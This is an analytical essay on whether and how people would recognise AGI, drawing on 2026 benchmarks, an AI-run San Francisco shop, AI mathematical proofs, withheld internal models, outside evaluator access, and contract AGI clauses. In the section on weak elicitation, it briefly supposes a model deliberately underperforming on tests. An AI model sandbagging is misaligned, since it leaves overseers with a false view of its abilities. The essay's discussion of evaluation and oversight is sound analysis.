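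Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's 80% horizon from a few minutes to half an hour, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that systematic errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the rate at which the horizons double is robust.

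Time horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, and the people timed on them had little background knowledge of each project, like new employees. On the more varied projects in the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on those that had taken people longer, so no single task length marks the limit of what a model can do. The models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes.

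The best recent evidence from real work comes from the AI companies themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents affect the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without human help, agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

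Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such internal data with the benchmark trend. He reconstructs an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in September 2026, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he matches the models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

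Part of that gap may exist because staff gave the agents some jobs that were impossible, an objection Naam considers. If 15% of the jobs were impossible, a system would need to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and if 20% were impossible, it would need to succeed at all the rest. An 80% horizon from real work is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often people succeed at the same jobs.

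*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's own update, is meant to address some of these weaknesses. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, but they rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work and models from a year earlier "clearly below" it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are difficult because they require judging quality, and a computer cannot check the answers.

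### An AI manager in a San Francisco shop

Running a business requires this sort of judgment every day. Andon Labs began with an AI-operated vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office and moved on to shops and cafes within a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Its shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit.

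Luna, the AI running a San Francisco store, posted job advertisements, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also managed stock, prices and suppliers, while human employees greeted customers and filled the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Within two weeks, the shop had problems with its staff schedule and large orders of things it did not need. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

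Huxiu reports that the shop fell behind on the rent, granted employees' requests for leave without proper thought and lost $62,000 in its first four months. At that rate, $100,000 would last about six and a half months.

The loss alone is weak evidence about Luna's ability, because many new shops lose money at first and nobody ran a similar one with a human manager. The unpaid rent and the careless approval of leave are stronger evidence, because paying rent and checking leave requests are not intellectually hard, and a competent manager would rarely get them wrong. The trial does show that an AI agent can do most of a manager's separate tasks, including recruitment, which would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, but Luna was not consistent enough to keep the business solvent.

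### Mathematics in late 2026

In mathematics, AI has gone far beyond what an ordinary professional can do. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the subject, was proved with AI in November 2026. This conjecture from 1859 says where a certain function equals zero, and so how regularly the prime numbers are distributed.

On October 26, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four-dimensional spacetime. Physicists had used the theory for decades without such a proof. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes the result, which settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The other half, which concerns the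 smallest possible mass of the theory's particles, was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but complained, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that it did not properly credit the earlier human work on which it rests.

In six papers dated December 4, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture says that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere point for point, without tearing, can also match it smoothly. The model constructed "exotic" spheres for which every such match has a kink somewhere. GeekRadar (2026) explains in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

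AI has now made revolutionary breakthroughs in mathematics, a standard that Chen and colleagues did not require. The results are also strong evidence that these models can do more than repeat what people have written. The Yang–Mills proof builds on earlier work, as do nearly all human proofs.

In the same year that AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an AI manager failed to pay the rent. Training partly explains this contrast. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and developers reward its successes, works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming.

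The other part is that the two kinds of work treat failure differently. Imagine a system that finds a certain proof in only 1% of its attempts, and a checker that rejects every wrong one. If the attempts are independent, 500 of them will almost certainly contain a success:

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$$

Now imagine a manager that handles each of its duties correctly 99% of the time. It gets through 100 duties without a mistake only about a third of the time:

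$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Mathematicians need only one correct proof and can discard the failed attempts, but a shop has to deal with the consequences of every order it places. The proofs of 2026 therefore show that AI can reach extraordinary depth, but they are weak evidence of how reliably the same model would do a job in which mistakes do serious damage and nobody catches them in time.

### Language models and robots

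Much economically valuable work is physical, from nursing to plumbing, and OpenAI's definition of AGI makes no exception for it.

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis put general-purpose language models in control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot and gave them ten household and industrial tasks. The models could practise before the test. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. With only 100 episodes, chance could move that figure by about ten points either way.

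This is good evidence of breadth, since the model belongs to the same family that writes software and plays unfamiliar games. It is weaker evidence about housework, because a simulation leaves out much of what makes a stranger's kitchen difficult, such as a stuck drawer or a wet floor, and a home robot that failed in four episodes out of ten would need constant supervision. By the AGI Society's reasoning, the result also counts only for GPT-6.2 Astra and cannot make up for missing evidence about GPT-6 Astra, the version Brockman and Huang were discussing.

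### Adoption, profits and missing ability

If AI could already do most paid work, one might expect it to be transforming companies' results. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

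McKinsey's figure counts companies, so it could stay the same while profits from AI grew quickly at the firms that already had them. Profits also exclude what users gain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that US consumers get $172 billion a year in benefits beyond what they pay. Job cuts are a more direct sign that AI is replacing workers, and employers attributed more than 100,000 of them to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. But an employer's stated reason for a layoff may not be the real one, and 100,000 is a small number compared with a US workforce of more than 160 million.

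When AI has only a small effect, the systems may be unable to do more, or people may be slow to use what the systems can do, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect from the history of electricity. The total saving does not show which explanation is right. A company that saves 1% of its labour with AI might use it for half its work and save 2% of the effort there, which suggests a weak tool. Or it might use AI for a twentieth of its work and save 20% of the effort there, which suggests a good tool that few people have taken up.

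Data of the following kinds would help to tell the two apart:

| What to measure | If ability is the limit | If uptake is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Results of firms that reorganise fully around AI, chosen at random | Little better than other firms | Much better than other firms |
| Gains over several years from one unchanged model | Soon level off | Keep growing as people adapt |
| Effect of a better model when nothing else changes | Large | Small |
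| Time people spend checking and correcting the AI | High | Low |
| Why firms abandon AI projects | Too many errors | Law, training, old software or staff resistance |

The random choice in the first row matters because firms that choose to reorganise around AI probably have the work best suited to it. The measurements should also compare people and AI on the same tasks and include the harm from undetected mistakes. Surveys of how many companies use AI cannot provide these measurements.

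OpenAI's own research comes close to a natural test of whether slow uptake or limited ability holds these systems back, since its staff know the technology well and have every reason to use it. Udinmwen reports that the company's researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Slow uptake can hardly explain why those agents fail at three-quarters of the complex inference coding tasks. It cannot explain the Remote Labor Index results either, because the testers handed each system the project and waited. In both cases the limit is mostly ability. But the same agents pass 79% of checks on training runs, so a company that does all of its similar monitoring by hand is leaving existing ability unused.

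## Why a crossing could be missed

A company that doesn't use all of an AI system's abilities may not know how much the system can do, so it could miss that the system is AGI. This kind of ignorance would probably last weeks or months. Recognition could also be delayed for many years if people knew all the facts about what a system can do but disagreed about what to call it.

### Weak elicitation

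A low score looks the same whether the model lacks an ability or a poor harness got in its way. For example, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview of the model on June 26. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced the general release on July 9 and reported that the model scored 7.78% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. On July 29, 33 days after the preview and 20 days after the general release, OpenAI's researchers explained that the harness had been discarding the model's reasoning after every move.

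The problem may predate the model. ARC Prize tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in the spring, so if it used the same harness then, months passed before anyone publicly explained the problem. OpenAI adds that earlier scores on a public benchmark, which it also found surprisingly low, were likewise caused by a generic harness that dropped reasoning.

Ordinary users lost nothing, because ChatGPT and Codex already retained the model's reasoning. Public evidence also suggested that Sol could learn unfamiliar games. It had finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, and Ethan Mollick, who writes about the uses of AI, showed it beating a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. The score misled people who relied on that one benchmark. If a bad harness hid a general system's ability on one test, other uses would probably reveal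 it, unless nearly everyone ran the system badly in the same way.

Faulty settings could hide a general system for weeks or a few months. An ability that needs a scaffold nobody has thought of could stay hidden for longer, and might never be found in the model that first had it. GPT-6 Astra replaced Sol as OpenAI's leading model after about two months, and few people go back to test an old model with new software. If a better scaffold appears later, engineers will try it on the newest model and credit that model with the ability. A model might also deliberately underperform on tests, and better settings would not correct that.

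### Models that stay inside the company

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told the news site Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some of the unreleased models' results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to present the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of other mathematical results.

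Mills writes that the internal models do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field, which is the standard for superintelligence. A model could fall well short of that standard and still match people across most cognitive tasks. The sources describe advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research. They did not say whether the models can remember last month's work or run a shop, and failures at tasks like these count most against the public models. The article is good evidence that companies are holding back very deep abilities, but it contains little evidence about how broad those abilities are.

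Two models from the summer of 2026 show how long a company may keep a model to itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data and which it had no plans to release. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions that never become products. The improvement was smaller than the one Anthropic had seen earlier that year from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, so Model 2 was probably not a large hidden advance. OpenAI was holding back GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that by September 1 OpenAI was promising a broad release soon.

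Astra was delayed by weeks, but Model 2 may never be released. Mills reports that staff are debating whether to reserve future leading models for internal use. If the companies do so, the public could see only weaker systems for years. Staff would know what the strongest models could do, so AGI would go unnoticed only by people outside the companies.

### What outside evaluators can see

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Testing only before release also can't reveal anything about a model that its developer never intends to release.

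Outside evaluators' access to AI companies' internal models has improved during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The four-week exercise assessed whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) goes further, announcing "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

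OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, who will study whether its models behave as intended and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. Transluce has six weeks on site to review tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

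METR's longest study so far shows what the public can learn from such access. Between August and October, a small team spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team saw performance data for released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

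Six people who use a company's internal tools every day would probably notice within weeks if one of its models could do nearly any colleague's job. They could then tell the public that something important had happened, though perhaps they couldn't say how they knew. At OpenAI, an evaluator with a six-week assignment on deception might never see the relevant work. Judging whether a model is AGI isn't part of the evaluators' job in any of these programmes, so they would reach an answer only in the course of other work.

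### Standards that rise

The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. In *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field, Pamela McCorduck described how, whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, critics replied that this was not really thinking. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports a similar argument by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter that people dismiss such tasks as mere mechanical skills to preserve humanity's distinction. Chess mattered much less in discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, the news attracted little attention.

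The article also quotes a friend of its author, who thinks that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike or even superhuman. That may be true, but they might have changed their minds after using it for a month and finding that it forgot everything they told it.

Standards should rise when a test turns out to be easier to pass than people expected. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), for example, Hofstadter speculated that no program would beat every human at chess unless it had general intelligence. If he had been right, a victory over the world champion would have been excellent evidence of AGI. But Deep Blue beat the champion and could do nothing else. Its win showed that a machine can play superb chess by searching through enormous numbers of moves, so people were right to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence.

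A revised test is more likely to be fair rather than evasive if the critic can explain how a system passed the old test without the ability it was meant to detect, and if ordinary people meet the new standard. Demands for prizewinning fiction or a fortune on the stock market fail the second condition, since almost nobody has managed either. It is fairer to require that a system learn from months in a job, because most employees do. That objection to current systems can't be dismissed as an example of the AI effect.

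ARC Prize designs its benchmarks to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. This is a sensible way to guide research, but it means that there will nearly always be a new benchmark on which AI does badly, right up to AGI and perhaps for a while after it. Anyone who judges progress only by the newest test will therefore keep seeing AI fail, even if ARC Prize never changes its standard for AGI. It did not change that standard after Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, because it had ruled out the test as proof of AGI in advance.

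Standards for intelligence can always rise further, so they could delay recognition indefinitely. If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right in 2023, most people have refused to recognise AGI for three years while using it every day. But the AI effect doesn't conceal any ability, because people who refuse to call a system intelligent can still see that it writes their software.

### Tests that saturate or come too late

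A test measures a system best when its questions are neither far too hard nor far too easy for that system. In 22 months, Humanity's Last Exam went from being far too hard for AI models towards being too easy. When Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

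The improvement was large, but smaller than those two figures suggest. Phan and colleagues had rejected questions that the leading models of the time could answer, so the first scores were low partly by design. Claude Fable 5.2 also had tools, which the earlier models did not have.

Percentages also make equal improvements look unequal. In the simplest statistical model of a test, where all the questions are equally hard, a given gain in ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor wherever the system starts. If $p$ is the old score and the odds double, the new score is

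$$p' = \frac{2p}{1 + p}$$

| Score before | Score after the odds double | Visible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 14.8% | 6.8 points |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| 98% | 99.0% | 1.0 point |

When models score near the maximum on a benchmark, any further improvement is so small that luck could easily account for it. By late November the leading models scored between 97.7% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so a much more capable successor could hardly stand out on that test.

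Humanity's Last Exam has another weakness as a sign of AGI. Its specialist questions come from many fields, and a typical educated adult would probably get almost none of them right. Models may therefore have passed the ordinary human level on this kind of question before the exam existed, without any score showing it. The exam is useful for comparing models with one another, but neither 8% nor 74.2% is the score at which a model matches a person.

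Researchers can also detect a crossing too late because they have not built a test or because nobody has run it. Burnell and colleagues still lack good tests for several of their ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues have a usable test, but a year after GPT-5's release their website listed no score for a newer model. A system could have met their definition in that time without anyone scoring it, although what we know about memory in current models makes that unlikely.

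### Uneven abilities and partial views

OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how different the same model can look to people in different lines of work:

| Kind of task | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security puzzles | Capture-the-Flag Challenges | 96.7% |
| Very hard mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% |
| Operating a computer | OSWorld 2.0 | 62.6% |
| Long analyses in genomics | GeneBench Pro | 28.7% |
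| Business workflows | AutomationBench | 18.1% |
| Unfamiliar games | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% |

These tests differ in difficulty, so the scores of 83% in mathematics and 18.1% in business workflows cannot be directly compared as distances from the human level. Still, a mathematician and an office manager who each tried Sol on their own work could form opposite opinions of it, both based accurately on their own experience.

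More users do not solve this problem. A system might match professionals in seven fields out of ten, with its users spread evenly across all ten. If each user judges it only by their own work, seven in ten will think it is general and three in ten will disagree, however many users there are. Observers could correct the error only by comparing results across fields, which few people do outside formal testing.

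Many of the people who talk most about AI write software, where current systems do especially well, so jaggedness can lead to premature announcements of AGI as easily as late ones. Weak elicitation can also make a model look more jagged than it is, as the harness did with Sol's score on the games.

Under a definition that requires human level in every major ability, a system that is strong in some fields and weak in others isn't AGI, and users in the weak fields are right to say so. Once developers fix the last serious weakness, people may be late to notice. A lawyer who gave up on AI after it invented a citation may not try again for a year or more, and may keep repeating a complaint that is no longer true. Formal tests can correct such impressions quickly. ARC Prize's results changed so much between spring and September that opinions about AI's ability on that kind of task were badly out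 of date within a few months.

### Dates that appear only in hindsight

Shehu, an AI researcher who also directs the use of AI at a large public university, predicts in *Beyond the AGI Spectacle* that people will recognise AGI "only in retrospect". Shehu gives email as an example. Email software first filtered spam, then picked out important messages, then suggested replies, and can now handle a whole exchange with little help. Nobody could name the day on which email software stopped being a tool and started acting for its user.

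The main change in this example is how much people let the software decide. Shehu expects AGI to be a cumulative handover of decisions to systems that people can no longer check, rather than one system becoming generally capable. By most definitions that isn't AGI, since people could hand over many decisions to narrow programs or refuse to hand over any to a general one. But a gradual rise in ability makes it hard to date AGI's arrival for a similar reason, even if everyone agrees on the definition.

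Suppose that AGI requires a score of 95 on some agreed scale, that the best system gains $r$ points a month, and that each measurement could be wrong by $m$ points in either direction. Testers cannot tell which side of the line the system is on while its true score is within $m$ points of 95, a period that lasts

$$\frac{2m}{r}\ \text{months}$$

If test scores have a margin of error of 3 points either way and rise by 1 point a month, the crossing could have happened at any time in a six-month period. If scores rise three times as fast, that period shrinks to two months. Faster progress therefore makes the date easier to determine, provided that testers keep up.

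A dispute at Anthropic in 2026 shows how a crossing could be missed. The company has set an early warning threshold for AI that automates research, which is not the same as AGI. On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models as of July 15 had plausibly crossed the threshold already, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The review came 113 days after that date and still did not establish whether the models had crossed the threshold.

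Anthropic and METR gave similar estimates of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that the speedup was less than twofold. In the version it showed METR, the company put its central estimate slightly under two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Such measurements are much too rough to separate 1.97 from 2. Lorica notes that in METR's own study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks.

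If specialists with private data could not settle after nearly four months whether models had crossed a numerical line, they are unlikely to do better with a vaguer threshold such as "most cognitive tasks". Even when a definition has been turned into a test, recognition of a crossing seems likely to take several months. Historians may still be choosing a date decades later if no such test exists.

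### Why AGI could not stay hidden for long

There are good reasons to doubt that a general system could go unnoticed for years. One is the number of people trying. Suppose that only one attempt in a million would reveal a hidden ability, and that users make ten million independent attempts. The chance that all of them miss it is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10^{7}} \approx e^{-10} \approx 0.00005$$

This argument is strong for abilities that show up in a single conversation. It is weaker for abilities that need special software, because most people use the same few applications with the same settings, so their attempts are far from independent. It hardly applies to learning a job over several months, which few users have tried to test. Finding one surprising ability also does not show that a system is general, which would take evidence from many fields.

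Competition also limits how long a laboratory could keep AGI secret. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model, it said the model was three to six months behind the leading ones, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If a laboratory built AGI and kept it inside, rivals at that distance would soon have something similar, and the secret would last only if all of them kept quiet. But DeepSeek could compare its model only with those it knew about, so if the leader holds its best model back for another three months, the real gap is six to nine months. The gap could grow further if the hidden model helps to build its successor. Lorica reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Competition therefore makes a secret of several years unlikely, but a laboratory could easily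 keep one from its rivals for several months.

A crossing would be harder to keep from journalists, since more than two dozen people have already talked to Axios about the models in question. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to announce what they have. OpenAI and Anthropic publicised mathematical results from internal models that were still unreleased, and Brockman was willing to call Astra AGI within days of its launch. The employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety and release too much.

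Companies have reasons both to announce AGI and to avoid the term. Axios noted in September that both companies, before their planned share offerings, had to persuade investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. Announcing AGI would help persuade investors but could badly damage the companies' case to governments. Some contracts have also given companies reasons to delay or hurry such an announcement. A company in that position might show off everything its system can do but avoid calling it AGI.

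These arguments are strongest against claims of a dramatic secret, such as a hidden system that could replace most of a company's staff, and much weaker against claims of a system that only just qualifies as AGI. Users of the second kind of system would see a new model slightly better than the last one, rivals would have something close to it, and its makers would have no spectacular result to announce. It could be on sale for months before anyone ran the tests that would show it qualified.

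## Who could declare that AGI has arrived

Even after all the necessary tests, someone would have to decide whether the results amounted to AGI, and no public authority has that job. Greg Brockman told reporters that the US government had looked at GPT-6 Astra before its launch and had no changes to request. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that this review is voluntary and does not amount to approval, and that the European Commission can use its own evaluation powers only once a model is on the market. Neither procedure is meant to decide whether a model is AGI. The best-known claims that AGI has arrived have therefore come from people with a stake in the answer.

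### What Brockman and Huang said

At a press briefing for Astra's launch on September 3, 2026, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people looking back would probably date AGI to about this time. "I think it might be about this model", he added, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to judge whether Astra met the definition. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. According to Siegler, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

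Brockman gave his own opinion and a guess about future historians, while OpenAI declared nothing. He did not say which definition of AGI he meant. Constantin says OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, whereas the company's charter uses the economic definition. Brockman singled out computer use, where Astra works through spreadsheets and forms "often at superhuman speed". Fast work does not help meet either definition if it is wrong, and Astra failed 27% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, according to OpenAI's own figures.

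Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on September 6. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that he had already made the claim in March, when he pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw and said that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. On an August 26 earnings call, he called the AGI milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. That standard drops the requirement that AGI be general, since Deep Blue would count as AGI for chess.

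Huang's company had a good deal to gain. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, with 400,000 more on the way. *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (Reuters, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Nvidia also planned to invest $30 billion in OpenAI. This doesn't make Huang wrong, but an announcement is good evidence only if the speaker would have kept quiet had it been false, and both men had reason to praise an impressive model even if it fell somewhat short of AGI.

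Two Australian specialists answered them in Information Age. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, said he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right, but a few such failures would disprove only the claim that Astra has matched *all* human cognitive abilities. Chen and colleagues require "almost all", and people have silly blind spots too.

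Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, criticized the definitions. If AGI means being smarter than humans, she asked, which humans, at what, and with what tools and memory? The charter's definition also ranks economic output above care, ethical judgment and social knowledge. She concluded that Astra had not achieved AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her reasons support a weaker conclusion, that nobody has shown Astra to be AGI, because the lack of an agreed definition makes a confident denial equally hard to justify.

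### OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft

For nearly seven years, a declaration of AGI could have had legal consequences. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, it gained rights to sell only what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI" technologies. The contract became public years later as a trial exhibit. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page contract defines AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's charter does.

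OpenAI's board was to decide when a system met that description. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that if the six directors found that a system was AGI, it would be excluded from Microsoft's licence and other commercial terms. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare early, since it could then keep its best technology for itself or bargain for better terms. OpenAI had a reason to hold back too, because Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in the company and could have become a hostile partner after a declaration. Microsoft had a strong reason to deny that AGI had arrived, but it had no vote in the decision. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration.

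Willison cites a report by The Information that a 2023 agreement added a financial condition, under which AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft, because OpenAI could not declare AGI to escape its obligations to investors before it could pay them in full. Because the condition concerned the ability to earn profits, not profits already earned, someone would have had to judge a sales forecast, and a company that wanted to declare AGI would have produced an optimistic one.

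In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including those built after AGI, so a declaration could no longer immediately end its access to the technology. But the panel's agreement would still have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts that share at 20%, so OpenAI would have kept another $2 billion of every $10 billion in later revenue. Verification would also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods if it came before 2030.

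The panel was an improvement, since OpenAI could no longer profit from a declaration that independent experts thought false. However, on the published terms the panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so it could not start an inquiry if the company stayed silent. The announcement also did not name any members or describe a test for AGI.

The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contract's definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same. Two months later they removed the trigger. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. GeekWire cites a report that the cap is $38 billion. At a rate of 20%, OpenAI would reach it after

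$$\frac{\$38\ \text{billion}}{0.20} = \$190\ \text{billion}$$

of revenue, whether or not any of its systems was AGI.

| Terms | Who decided | Effect of declaring AGI | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft loses rights to the new system | OpenAI to declare early, Microsoft to deny |
| Reported 2023 threshold | Depends on a forecast of profits | The same, but only once investors can get their full return | OpenAI to forecast high, Microsoft to forecast low |
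| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Revenue share and some exclusive rights end | OpenAI to declare when it could persuade the panel |
| From April 2026 | Nobody | None under this agreement | Publicity |

Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era 129 days after the trigger disappeared. Under the October terms, journalists and Microsoft's lawyers would immediately have asked whether his remark counted as a declaration by OpenAI. He could now make it without contractual consequences, so it is less informative than a formal declaration to a panel would have been. Siegler thinks "AGI" has become a marketing term and that OpenAI was flippant to use it, especially while public hostility to AI was growing.

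Another contract may have created the opposite incentive by tying a payment to reaching AGI. Reuters reported in February, again citing The Information, that $35 billion of Amazon's planned investment in OpenAI could depend on either a share offering or an AGI milestone. Altman denied the reported AGI trigger. The filing confirms that a milestone exists, but as GeekWire explains, Amazon blacked out what it is, and journalists are speculating when they link it to AGI. It could just as well be a sales target.

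### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and put $38 million into it, tried to bring the question before a judge. He sued in March 2024 and refiled the case in federal court a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). The first complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Battle of the Tech Titans, Musk v. Altman*, alleged that "on information and belief, GPT-4 is an AGI algorithm". Lawyers use "on information and belief" for something their client believes but does not know at first hand. If the allegation was true, GPT-4 fell outside Microsoft's licence.

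Musk's complaint relied on a paper about GPT-4 by Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft. They had called the model an early and "still incomplete" version of AGI, which supports Musk only if an incomplete version counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues later scored GPT-4 at 27 out of 100 on their definition of AGI.

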